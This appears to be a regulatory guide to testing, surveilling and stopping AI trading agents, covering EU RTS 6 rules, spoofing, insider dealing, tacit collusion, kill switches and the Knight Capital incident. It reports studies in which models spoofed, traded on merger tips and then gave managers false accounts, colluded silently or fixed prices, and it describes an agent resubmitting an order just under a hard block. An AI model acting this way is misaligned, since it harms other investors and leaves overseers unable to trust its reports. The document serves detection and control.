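Known weaknesses are a good source of test cases. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four AI models on stock market predictions in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. The models' failures included financial misconceptions, reliance on outdated information, and errors that carried over from one reasoning step to the next. The fund's test cases should include last week's prices labelled as today's and a holding quoted in the wrong currency.

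Backtests need repetition too. If an owner runs the same backtest 20 times, the middle and worst results are more informative than the best, which is only the luckiest of the 20. Repetition is also a practical way to meet FMSB's demand for reproducible outputs. No one may be able to reproduce a particular order, but two sets of 300 runs should contain similar proportions of each decision.

### Tests that EU rules require

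RTS 6 requires firms to carry out conformance tests, stress tests and scenario analysis. ESMA accepts that simple trading needs less testing than complex trading, but it expects every firm to document its methods and the internal approvals for deploying an algorithm.

Conformance testing checks that the firm's software works correctly with the trading venue's system. Suppose the fund sends an order to sell 50,000 shares and the venue finds buyers for 30,000. The software should record the other 20,000 as unsold. If it treats the incomplete sale as a failure and sends the whole order again, it could sell 80,000. Most of these tests cover ordinary code, but a language-model agent needs extra ones because the model may respond to a rejected order by trying a different size or a different fund.

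Firms must also test that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets. The fund could replay a 10 percent fall in five minutes, then repeat it with a frozen price feed, a trading halt and almost no buyers. The agent passes if it neither trades on the frozen prices nor sends orders repeatedly during the halt. The same set of tests should include the security tests described earlier, such as false news and altered position records.

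Testing one agent alone can miss harm that comes from many agents acting alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a crash the size of the one in May 2010, in which prices fell by 9.2 percent. Adding 400 agents whose model sold as prices fell increased the drop to 17.3 percent. The simulation is simplified, and its agents were unusually alike, but accounts that share a model and a news feed may be alike too. A platform can test for this by running hundreds of copies of its agent in the same simulated market.

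The capacity test is more precise and requires the firm's systems to cope with twice the highest volume of messages and of trades in the previous six months. If the firm's busiest day had 40,000 messages and 3,000 trades, it would have to show it can handle 80,000 and 6,000. Doubling the messages is fairly easy to simulate. ESMA recognises that doubling the trades is harder, because a full test runs from generating the order to processing it after the trade. For trades, it therefore asks for reasonable assurance.

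In a language-model system, the model may be the slowest part. TradingAgents makes 11 model calls for each decision, so a day with 1,000 decisions needs 11,000 calls and a test at twice that volume needs 22,000. The supplier may limit how many calls a customer can make, so the firm has to find out what its agent does when it reaches that limit. In one of the live fleets described earlier, a quota error left positions without stop-losses. If the previous six months were calm, twice their peak may be less than a crisis would bring, so a cautious firm would also test at the level of its busiest day on record.

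### Which changes call for retesting

A test result applies only to the version tested. To help firms recognise a material change, ESMA gives a non-exhaustive list of six kinds of change that should prompt them to consider retesting. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the fund's agent.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | For the fund's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | New wording in the agent's instructions |
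| Execution behaviour | Order types, splitting of orders, routing | Selling over an hour instead of a day |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Adding a gold fund |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers | Raising the 10 million euro hard block |
| External dependencies | Replacing outside providers or data feeds; changes to trading systems or access | Moving to another company's language model |
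| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | Retraining the volume forecast |

Updates to a rented language model can also be material changes, though ESMA does not mention them. The retest of FinMem suggests how much results can vary with the model. Over the same six months, FinMem gained 19.9 percent on Tesla shares with GPT-4o mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o. On Microsoft shares, it lost 7.1 percent with GPT-4o mini and gained 12.8 percent with GPT-4o. Some of the gap may be random variation between runs, which is another reason to repeat each test.

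A firm cannot approve a change it doesn't know about, so it should negotiate with its supplier for a fixed version and for notice before that version is replaced. It can then run the old and new versions on the same cases. If their orders differ in 12 of 300 cases, staff can examine those 12 before deciding whether to switch. Running a smaller set of cases every morning could reveal an unannounced update.

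Small recalibrations are easier to miss. Suppose an AI model adjusts the fund's equity target each month, and the fund retests only when the target moves by more than 2 percentage points from the previous month's. If each adjustment adds half a point, none triggers a retest. After a year, the target has risen from 60 to 66 percent, above the fund's 65 percent limit, and the agent's equity target is 6.4 million euros higher than that of the version the fund tested. If the fund instead compared each new target with the last one it tested, it would retest in the fifth month, when the target reached 62.5 percent.

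Replacing the model can also make old test data useless. Market data from July to November 2026 is a fairly clean test for GPT-6 Astra, but a model trained in 2027 may have those months in its training data. An owner who moves to a new model every few months may never collect a full year of clean results, and would have to rely mainly on repeated test cases, paper trading and live trading with a small amount of money.

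## Detecting market manipulation, insider dealing and collusion

A trading agent can pass its owner's tests and still make money illegally. It may mislead other traders about demand, trade on inside information, or hold back from competing so that it and its rivals all earn more. It can do this without being told to, because if it is rewarded for profit or told to seek it, with no limits on how, a forbidden trade may be its most profitable option.

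### Spoofing by agents that only seek profit

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, in order to mislead other traders. Suppose an agent has to sell 50,000 shares, each priced at 48 euros. It first places buy orders for 200,000 shares just below the market price. Other traders take this as strong demand and raise their own offers to 48.10 euros. The agent sells at that price, then cancels its buy orders. The extra profit is:

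50,000 × 0.10 = 5,000 euros

A reinforcement-learning trader rewarded for sale proceeds earns 5,000 euros more from this sequence than from an honest sale, and the cancelled orders cost it nothing. It can learn the sequence without any concept of deception, because training reinforces whatever earned more.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviews simulations in which trading models learned to manipulate markets. In one, a reinforcement-learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing, as long as it could place and cancel limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better. In another, a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market-making, the legitimate practice of quoting prices to both buyers and sellers.

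Researchers then tried to train the models not to spoof. They used a second model to detect spoofing by the order-generating model, which eventually learned to make markets without spoofing because every other strategy was detected. For the reinforcement-learning trader, they used known spoofing strategies to train an internal check that steered it away from similar sequences of orders. This reduced spoofing significantly, but a check built from known strategies may miss a new one.

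Kurshan and colleagues propose placing such checks beside each model, across the whole firm and at the regulator. They claim in the abstract that these layers quarantine harmful behaviour in real time, but in the case study they only sketch where each check would go and do not report testing the layers together.

When an agent only rebalances a portfolio, preventing manipulation that relies on simultaneous buy and sell orders is easier than detecting it. The agent can decide how much to sell and leave the orders to ordinary code that never has buy and sell orders open in the same security at once. A market-making agent cannot work under that rule, so its owner has to rely more on surveillance.

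### Proving intent when a model placed the order

The law often depends on what a trader knew or intended. This table simplifies the main tests:

| Conduct | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal | In futures markets, intent to cancel at the time of placing the order |
| Insider dealing | Possessing inside information and using it to trade | Trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, knowingly or recklessly |
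| Collusion | An agreement or concerted practice between firms | An agreement between firms |

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets a regulator act against spoofing based on an order's effect, without proving intent, though criminal cases in the EU generally require that proof.

In a US spoofing case, the pattern of orders is rarely enough by itself to prove that a trader intended to cancel them, because honest traders also cancel many orders. Prosecutors therefore look for messages between traders or instructions to programmers. A reinforcement-learning policy contains neither, and no part of it plainly corresponds to an intention to cancel. A language model's stated reasons, as discussed earlier, are unreliable evidence of why it acted.

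Investigators therefore look for intent in the people who build and run the agent instead. A developer who rewards profit and forgets to penalise spoofing may only have been careless. The case is stronger against a manager who sees repeated alerts and leaves the agent running, because the manager then knows what the agent does.

*Artificial Insider* (2026), a legal article from Georgetown University, argues that generative and agentic AI increase insider-trading risks for brokers and investment advisers and create new ones. One department of a bank may hold inside information while another trades. Under EU rules, the bank can avoid the inference that it used the information if, among other conditions, its internal barriers ensured that the "natural person" who made the trading decision did not have it. This wording is difficult to apply when an agent makes the decision, because there may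 be no such person. A sensible supervisor would presumably ask what the agent could read, but the regulation does not state this explicitly.

### An insider tip and a false report

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and concealed the tip when reporting to its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the rates in that experiment are weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same.

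The behaviour has not always been easy to reproduce. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues got language models to disregard financial rules only after failed attempts to replicate the trading step. They did not test deception.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in October with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The agent sees a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip about a merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons and answers a direct question from its manager. No prompt tells it to use or hide the tip.

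The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathers information, a strategy agent makes a recommendation, and a third decides and reports. They used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of being caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model.

| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
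|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded and gave a false report | 32% | 62% |
| Also maintained the false account when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Single agents and teams that traded on the tip were about equally likely to misreport it, at 90.8 and 91.4 percent. Teams deceived more often overall mainly because they made more forbidden trades. Under the threat to the firm's survival, teams traded on the tip in 95.6 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for single agents.

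The experiment shows that splitting a decision between several agents is not a safeguard in itself. In the sequential version, each agent passed everything it had received, including the tip, to the next. None of the three team members had the job of objecting, so the experiment does not show that a risk agent would make matters worse.

The researchers first trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62 to 30 percent. Further training to match a smaller, honest model cut it to 15 percent. A firm could still hardly accept agents that trade on a tip and lie about it that often.

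These are the most recent rates, but they come from models that are older and smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which may behave better or worse. Another language model classified the responses, so some classifications may be wrong.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes the usual reading of the 2023 experiment. It argues that GPT-4 continued a story that the prompt had set up, and that the researchers did not show that the model had formed a deceptive aim of its own. It also notes that the framing of the instructions substantially changed how often the model traded on the tip. This is a good objection to the claim that the model intended to deceive, but it matters less to a firm, which would have to deal with a forbidden trade and a false report whatever the model intended.

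An owner can measure how much pressure matters by running the same temptation with and without it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a benchmark of agents facing economic incentives, divides the compliance rate under pressure by the rate in a matched control. If violations rise from 5 to 24 percent, the result is:

(1 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.8

A result below 1 means that pressure increased violations. An agent that passes only the calm version has not passed.

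### How two traders can profit by holding back

Traders can profit from collusion even when they never communicate. Suppose a share trades at 100 euros, two traders know it is worth 112, and each share they buy raises the price by 1 euro.

| Purchases | Price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 4 | 108 | 16 |
| Both hold back and buy 3 | 106 | 18 |
| One buys 4.5 while the other buys 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

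Both traders earn more by holding back, but either could earn an extra 2.25 euros in a single round by stopping. If that sets off two rounds of full competition, the trader who stopped loses 2 euros in each, or 4 in total, which is more than the extra 2.25 euros earned.

The working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether reinforcement-learning traders reach this outcome unaided. In each round, these traders learn the true value of a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and choose how much to trade. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market-maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the reinforcement-learning traders and the noise traders.

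The traders use Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each trade, the algorithm updates one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

At first the algorithm often acts at random to explore, but later it nearly always picks the action with the highest score. Two traders played until neither had changed strategy for a million rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

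They measured collusion on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When there was little random trading, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. This is similar to the table above, where a score of 0.75 means a profit of 17.5 euros instead of 16, or about 9 percent more.

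### Learned punishment and shared bias

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the trading algorithms came to hold back. The first is learned punishment. If all the algorithms hold back, the price moves only moderately towards the true value. If one trades aggressively, the price moves further, and in the next round they all trade aggressively. They have learned only that holding back is profitable after a moderate price move and that aggressive trading is profitable after a large one. They do not identify which algorithm traded aggressively first.

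The researchers tested this explanation by forcing one trader to trade more for a single round. It gained in that round, but both traders traded aggressively in the next round and earned less than usual. The researchers also shocked the price with unexpected noise orders. A very small shock brought no response, while three larger shocks of different sizes all triggered similarly aggressive trading, which is the pattern a threshold rule would produce. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, collusion fell to zero.

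Agents can learn to punish each other only if they can infer from the price how aggressively others traded. This requires little random trading and many investors who ignore news about value. Without those investors, the market-maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to protect their information, and the agents can infer too little from the price about what each of them did.

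The second route is a shared bias in learning, which appears when random trading is heavy or there are few investors of that kind. If an aggressive purchase coincides with a wave of random buying, the price jumps, the trader loses money, and the algorithm gives that action a very low score. It then stops choosing the action, so the score is never corrected. If the random orders go the other way, the score becomes too high, but the algorithm keeps repeating the action until further results correct it. This imbalance lowers the scores of large trades most, because random orders affect their profits more. Both traders end up too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution.

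When the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively in this kind of market, the other did not respond. The forced trader earned more from its larger trade for one round, but then returned to its usual trade size.

| | Learned punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random trading | Low | High, or any level if few investors ignore news about value |
| Investors who ignore news about value | Many | Few, or many if random trading is high |
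| Response when one trader breaks ranks | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |

The extra profit came from other investors. In the low-noise experiment, each trader earned about 54 units per round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In real markets, such investors might be private investors following price charts or pension funds hedging a risk. Collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less able to absorb orders.

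### Whether the simulated market is too simple

A market with two identical traders who know an asset's exact value is very different from a real exchange. Learning was also slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during US trading hours, even the fastest case would take more than three years.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms do not train such algorithms in live markets and that hedge funds often train them in simulated markets first, so a simulation resembles how the algorithms actually learn. They also say that giving the algorithms so little information made collusion harder, and that adding order flows or a longer price history strengthened collusion enforced by punishment. The results held when the market-maker also used Q-learning, although in the low-noise market collusion weakened as the number of traders grew beyond four.

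Slow training may be less of an obstacle to collusion with newer methods. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, which concerns shops' prices rather than trading, cites a 2026 study by Frick in which a more modern learning method reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning.

In the study's main experiments, the traders learned against each other, while rival firms would normally train their algorithms separately. Learned punishment may not persist under separate training, because it depends on how the other trader reacts. The learning bias seems more likely to persist, because each algorithm acquires it from noisy results. The study is good evidence that silent collusion is possible, but does not show that it is happening.

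It is also unclear whether language-model agents would behave this way. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may make the same errors, which could make them all too cautious. The evidence is clearer for agents that can communicate, although an investigator could read their messages. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models in a simulated auction could exchange messages, and OpenAI's o3 rated their games for illegality. It gave at least 7 out of 10 to 75 percent of Grok 4's games and 19 percent of Grok 3 Beta's. Because o3 was also one of the models tested, the ranking should be treated with caution.

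### Which order patterns to watch

The EU's RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, with alerts normally ready by the start of the next trading day. The Market Abuse Regulation requires brokers and trading venues to report suspicious orders as well as suspicious trades. This matters for spoofing, where the misleading orders never become trades.

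| Pattern | Possible abuse | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders cancelled just after a trade on the other side | Spoofing | A market-maker updating its quotes |
| Several orders at successive prices, cancelled together | Layering, a form of spoofing | A change in the agent's forecast |
| Two strategies with one owner trading with each other | Wash trading, which creates false volume | Two strategies with opposite forecasts |
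| An unusual purchase shortly before a major announcement | Insider dealing | A public signal or an ordinary rebalancing |

A simple measure compares the size of all orders with the size of completed trades. In the spoofing example, the agent placed orders for 250,000 shares and traded 50,000:

(250,000 ÷ 50,000) − 1 = 4

An honest market-maker can have a much higher ratio, so this figure is only a starting point. Comparing the agent's own cancellation rates in different situations is more informative. Suppose it normally cancels 30 percent of its large buy orders within five seconds, but 90 percent when it has just sold. The difference suggests that it placed those buy orders to help the sale. Forty such sequences in a month would need an explanation, though a single one could be a coincidence.

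A firm should run these checks on test results as well as live orders, so that it can catch an agent that spoofs in a simulated market before the agent harms anyone.

### Linking the orders to one strategy

Surveillance can miss spoofing that is split between two strategies. If strategy A places and cancels buy orders while strategy B sells 50,000 shares, neither strategy's orders look like spoofing on their own. For this reason, Kurshan and colleagues want firm-level checks to combine orders from all of a firm's agents.

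The firm therefore needs to examine the orders first in groups, by owner, security and time, and then separately to find the source. Every order, change and cancellation should carry a code for the strategy that decided on it. A code for the execution algorithm alone is not enough, because many strategies may share one algorithm.

Staff can then test whether the timing is a coincidence. Suppose B made 60 sales, and A had placed large buy orders in the ten seconds before 48 of them. If A did so before only 6 of 60 randomly chosen moments, the two are probably connected. The connection might be a shared signal, a shared memory or a reward based on their joint profit. To help find out which, staff can replay the same market data in a simulator with B switched off. If A stops placing the buy orders, its behaviour depends on B.

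Detection is harder when a customer has agents at two brokers, because neither broker sees both sets of orders. The trading venue or the regulator has to link the two.

### Comparing the agent's report with its orders

The insider-trading experiments give a strong reason not to rely on an agent's own account of a suspicious trade, even when it is asked directly. Among those that had given a false report, 96.5 percent of single agents and 99.8 percent of teams maintained it under questioning.

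In one example from Onyame and colleagues, a Llama model told its manager that market trends and technical indicators had prompted the purchase. In reasoning that the manager did not see, the model wrote that it had used the tip and needed to conceal this. Staff should keep such reasoning where the supplier makes it available, but reasoning that doesn't mention a tip does not prove that the agent didn't use one.

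The comparison should start from records that the agent cannot edit. Code outside the model lists everything the agent received before the order, with times, alongside the order and the agent's report. A reviewer can then check whether the indicators cited in the report were among the agent's inputs, whether they favoured buying, and whether the report omits any other input that favoured buying. In the experiment, the only public recommendation was to hold, so a reviewer would already have had reason to question a purchase.

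Staff can also repeat the rerun test described earlier with the tip removed. If the agent buys in 70 of 100 runs with the tip and in 4 of 100 without it, the tip almost certainly drove the trade, regardless of the reason given in the report. If the figures are 70 and 68, the agent would probably have bought without the tip. That would help explain the trade but might not settle whether the firm broke the law.

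### Keeping inside information away from the agent

Keeping inside information away from a trading agent is safer than trusting the agent to ignore it. The agent should have no access to files on planned mergers, unpublished results or clients' pending orders, and it should not share a searchable memory with an agent that does. Without this separation, a routine search could breach the information barriers at a bank whose advisers and traders use the same assistant.

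Code outside the model should also block trades in securities on a restricted list. If someone sends the agent a tip by mistake, staff can add the company to the list and remove the message from the agent's memory, but they also need to remove the tip from any summaries and other agents' notes that repeat it.

A restricted list can leak information. If an agent suddenly can't trade a company's shares, it may infer that a deal is coming and buy a competitor's shares instead. Banks therefore also keep confidential watch lists, which trigger a review by compliance staff without blocking the trade or telling the trader. The agent should not be able to read either list.

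Retail customers face a simpler version of this problem. An employee who connects an agent to both a work mailbox and a brokerage account may unknowingly give it unpublished results. The easiest precaution is to avoid giving the same agent access to both. The risk is small for the 60/40 fund, because news about one company seldom moves a broad exchange-traded fund much.

### Why silent collusion may escape notice

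Traders who collude by trading less than they would if they were competing produce none of the patterns in the surveillance table. Their orders are genuine, they complete their trades, and their information comes from lawful research. Their restraint looks like prudence. Each firm sees only its own agent, and the agents exchange no messages that an investigator could find.

According to Dou and colleagues, existing competition law largely does not cover this conduct because it relies on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Market abuse rules also fit poorly, because an order that is smaller than it would be under full competition does not obviously give a false signal.

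Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word collusion because he takes it to mean a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Their definition is based on behaviour instead. Traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain briefly, at the others' expense, by deviating from the shared behaviour. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. Brown's definition is closer to the legal one, but other investors lose money whichever definition is used.

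A firm that runs several learning agents can look for learned punishment by forcing one of them to trade more in a simulation and watching whether the others retaliate. This test would miss the learning bias, which produces no retaliation. To detect the bias, the firm can make the agents retry the large trades they abandoned, many times and under varied conditions, and check whether those trades would have been profitable. The firm can run these tests only on agents it controls.

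A regulator could compare trading across firms, as Kurshan and colleagues suggest, and look for informed traders whose orders respond less to news than they would under competition. But nobody observes that competitive response in a real market, and higher costs or lower risk limits would also make traders cautious. Even if a regulator were confident it had found silent collusion, there might be no agreement to prosecute.

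## Monitoring live trading and stopping it

Tests only cover situations the testers thought of, so once an agent trades with real money, someone has to notice when it goes wrong and be able to stop it. Stopping it requires care because the agent usually has both open orders and positions, and dealing with only some of them can leave the owner with more risk than before.

### What to watch

The 106 million euro fund could set alerts like these:

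| What to watch | Example of an alert | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | More than 30 in a minute, or any outside 10:00 to 17:00 | A loop, or a thief using the agent's credential |
| Positions | A difference from the broker's record that lasts 10 seconds | A lost confirmation or an altered file |
| Losses | Portfolio 5 percent below its peak | A market fall or bad trades |
| Blocked orders | Any hard block, or three soft blocks in a day | Wrong data, or an agent that keeps retrying |
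| Drift from the mandate | Half of the year's turnover limit used by the end of March | More trading than the owner expected |
| Tool errors | Two failed calls in a row, or no new price for a minute | An outage or a frozen price feed |

Losses can give a late or misleading warning of a fault. In the TradeTrap backtest, one agent earned more with a false position record than with a true one, so a loss alert would have missed the fault. Most losses come from the market. If equities fall by 10 percent and bonds stay the same, a portfolio with 60 percent in equities should lose 6 percent, so a loss of 8 percent leaves 2 percentage points to explain. Staff can find the unexplained part by comparing the actual result with what the morning's holdings would have returned without any trades.

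A blocked order may be the earliest sign of a fault, even though it does no damage. After the 10 million euro hard block stops an order for 12 million, a language model may respond to the error message by submitting one for 9.9 million. Under the fund's mandate, a person has to approve that second order, and the approval request should show the blocked order too.

A simple program will often halt when a price is missing, but an agent that uses a language model may keep trading on an old price from earlier in its context. Code outside the model should pause trading whenever a tool that supplies prices or positions fails.

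Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. If each row of the table produces one false alarm a month, staff will see 72 a year, perhaps alongside a single real fault. They may then start to ignore alerts, which can lead to failures like the one at Citigroup in 2022, when a desk did not escalate 284 of them.

### Who watches, and how fast

Article 16 of RTS 6, as reproduced in the Better Regulation database, requires both the trader and the independent risk function to monitor all algorithmic trading under the firm's trading code, including its clients' trading, whenever the firm is sending orders.

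The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. They must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers a circuit breaker, a pause in trading that a venue imposes after a large price move. The firm must test its contact procedures so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours. Trading venues also monitor trading themselves, and the FCA's *General monitoring obligations* set the same five-second limit for them.

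The time limit applies to the alert but not to the response. Suppose a faulty agent sends an order for 200,000 euros every second. If the alert appears after five seconds, the agent has already sent orders worth 1 million euros. If a person then takes two minutes to read the alert, understand it and act, the agent sends another 24 million euros' worth. The first response therefore has to be automatic. Code can block new orders immediately, which gives people time to decide what else to do.

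A retail customer has no one else monitoring the agent and may be asleep when a notification arrives. The simplest remedy is to let the agent trade only during hours when the customer can respond, as the fund's mandate does.

### Block, cancel, hold, hedge or close

The kill switch that RTS 6 requires acts only on orders, so the firm has to plan separately for the positions it already holds.

| Response | When it helps | Main danger |
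|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | In almost any fault | It also blocks trades that would reduce risk |
| Cancel open orders | The orders are wrong or nobody knows why they exist | It can remove stop-losses or leave a trade half finished |
| Hold positions | The owner can afford to wait | Prices may move against the account |
| Hedge, by adding an offsetting position | The risk is urgent but selling is slow or expensive | The hedge may not match the position |
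| Close positions | The owner should not hold them at all | Fast selling can be costly and push prices down |

Blocking new orders is usually the right first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. Cancelling all open orders is riskier because it would also remove any stop-loss orders the account relies on that the agent placed with the broker, and the blocked agent could not replace them. The kill switch should leave these stop-loss orders in place unless they are part of the fault.

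When trading is stopped, the best default for the 60/40 fund is to block new orders, cancel unfilled rebalancing orders, and hold its existing positions, since both of its exchange-traded funds are meant to be in the portfolio anyway. A highly leveraged account may not be able to wait, because the broker or exchange may liquidate its positions.

After stopping an agent, staff should check its positions with the broker before hedging or closing them. If the agent's file shows $4,000 of a share but the account holds only $2,000, an order based on the file would sell $2,000 of shares that the client does not own. If the account permits short selling, that order would leave the client with a new $2,000 short position.

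### How a stop can cause a loss

Suppose another fund's agent holds 50 million euros of shares it expects to do well (its long positions) and has sold short 50 million euros of shares it expects to do badly. If the whole market falls by 3 percent, the long side loses 1.5 million euros and the short side gains the same amount, so the fund breaks even.

Now suppose a fault appears in the algorithm that handles the short side, and the kill switch responds by closing that algorithm's positions. The fund buys back the shares it had sold short and still owns 50 million euros of others. If the market then falls by 3 percent:

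50 million × 3% = 1.5 million euros lost

| Response | Long | Short | Result of a 3 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both sides | 50 million | 50 million | 0 |
| Close only the short side | 50 million | 0 | Loss of 1.5 million |
| Close both sides | 0 | 0 | 0, less the cost of trading |

The same thing can happen when staff try to close both sides. If the purchases complete first and someone then cancels all open orders, the sales never happen. If the fund instead closes the two sides in matched steps of 5 million euros, it never has more than 5 million exposed, and a 3 percent fall on that amount would cost it 150,000 euros.

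Closing both sides means trading 100 million euros of shares. This would cost 50,000 euros at the 0.05 percent rate assumed earlier, but might cost ten times as much in a panic. If the short side is already closed, the fund could instead hedge by selling futures on a share index. If its own shares then fall by 3 percent and the index by only 2.5 percent, the fund still loses 250,000 euros.

A kill switch for a single algorithm needs a list of the other positions that depend on that algorithm. The person who presses the switch should see the exposure that will remain afterwards.

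### A stop that works without the agent or its vendor

Telling a language model to stop trading only adds another message to its input. The model may misread the message or not receive it until a long series of tool calls has finished. A prompt injection could also override the instruction.

A button on the vendor's website is better, but it can fail if the vendor's service goes down, leaving orders already at the exchange open. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial institutions not to rely on a single provider of critical software. ESMA's requirement that a firm be able to suspend trading without its vendor's consent addresses the legal side of this dependence, but the firm also needs a technical way to stop trading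 without using the vendor's systems.

The stop control should be at the broker or at the firm's own gateway, where every order has to pass through it. It should refuse new orders that carry the agent's credential, cancel the open orders it is set up to cancel, and stay on until a person resets it, because an agent that restarts automatically could otherwise send the same orders again. The firm should also have a second way to stop trading, such as a phone call to the broker from a member of staff whom the broker will recognise.

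Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. To keep the agent from trading unmonitored, the monitoring system can send the gateway a signal every ten seconds, and the gateway can block new orders if three signals in a row are missing.

Anyone on monitoring duty should be able to trigger the block alone, but restarting should require two people. This makes false alarms more likely, but they cost little for plain rebalancing. If a false alarm delays the fund's 2.4 million euro equity sale by a day and equities fall by 2 percent, the fund loses 48,000 euros on shares it meant to sell, though it could equally have gained if equities had risen. For the long and short fund, a one-sided stop is expensive enough that junior staff should be able to block orders but not close positions.

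The firm should practise using the stop with the vendor's service switched off, and measure how long it takes until no orders remain open.

### Where approving each trade stops being practical

Human approval can prevent many faults from reaching the market, but only at a modest pace. The number of reviewers a firm needs is:

reviewers = orders per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

The 60/40 fund might rebalance four times a year, with two parent orders each time, and one person can easily check all eight. An agent that changes its quotes once a second sends 3,600 orders an hour. If checking each order took one minute, the firm would need 60 people working without a break.

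Hiring enough reviewers to check every quote would not solve the problem, since each quote would still be at least a minute old by the time it reached the market. Approval is impractical when checking an order takes longer than the order remains worth placing. A quote remains worth placing for only a second or so, while a change in a pension fund's target weights may remain worth making however long the review takes.

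In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly described reliance on a human in the loop for every agent action as "unlikely to be realistic" and said that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. For a fast agent, that would mean people approving the mandate, the limits and each new version, and after that only the exceptions.

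Some agents fall in between, sending perhaps 20 orders an hour. A reviewer can approve each order at that rate, but may start approving them without checking. A firm can test for this by adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue and blocking them after review so they don't reach the market. If the reviewer approves 15 of 20 wrong orders, the firm should not count approval as a control.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

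Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, built up a huge unintended position when its software malfunctioned. No AI was involved, but it is the best-documented case of a firm that could see its software going wrong and could not stop it. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

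The fault began years earlier. Knight's order router, called SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to trading venues. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A cumulative check, like the one described earlier for the 60/40 fund, stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that check to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

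In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

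Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at about 8:01, which left staff almost an hour and a half to find the missing code before the open. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without checking how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

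Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an internal account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's main risk screen did not display the limits and issued no automatic alerts, so it relied on people watching it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

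Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders now activated it there too, which made the problem worse.

| What happened in about 45 minutes | Amount |
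|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Completed trades | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Unintended long positions | About 3.5 billion dollars, in 80 stocks |
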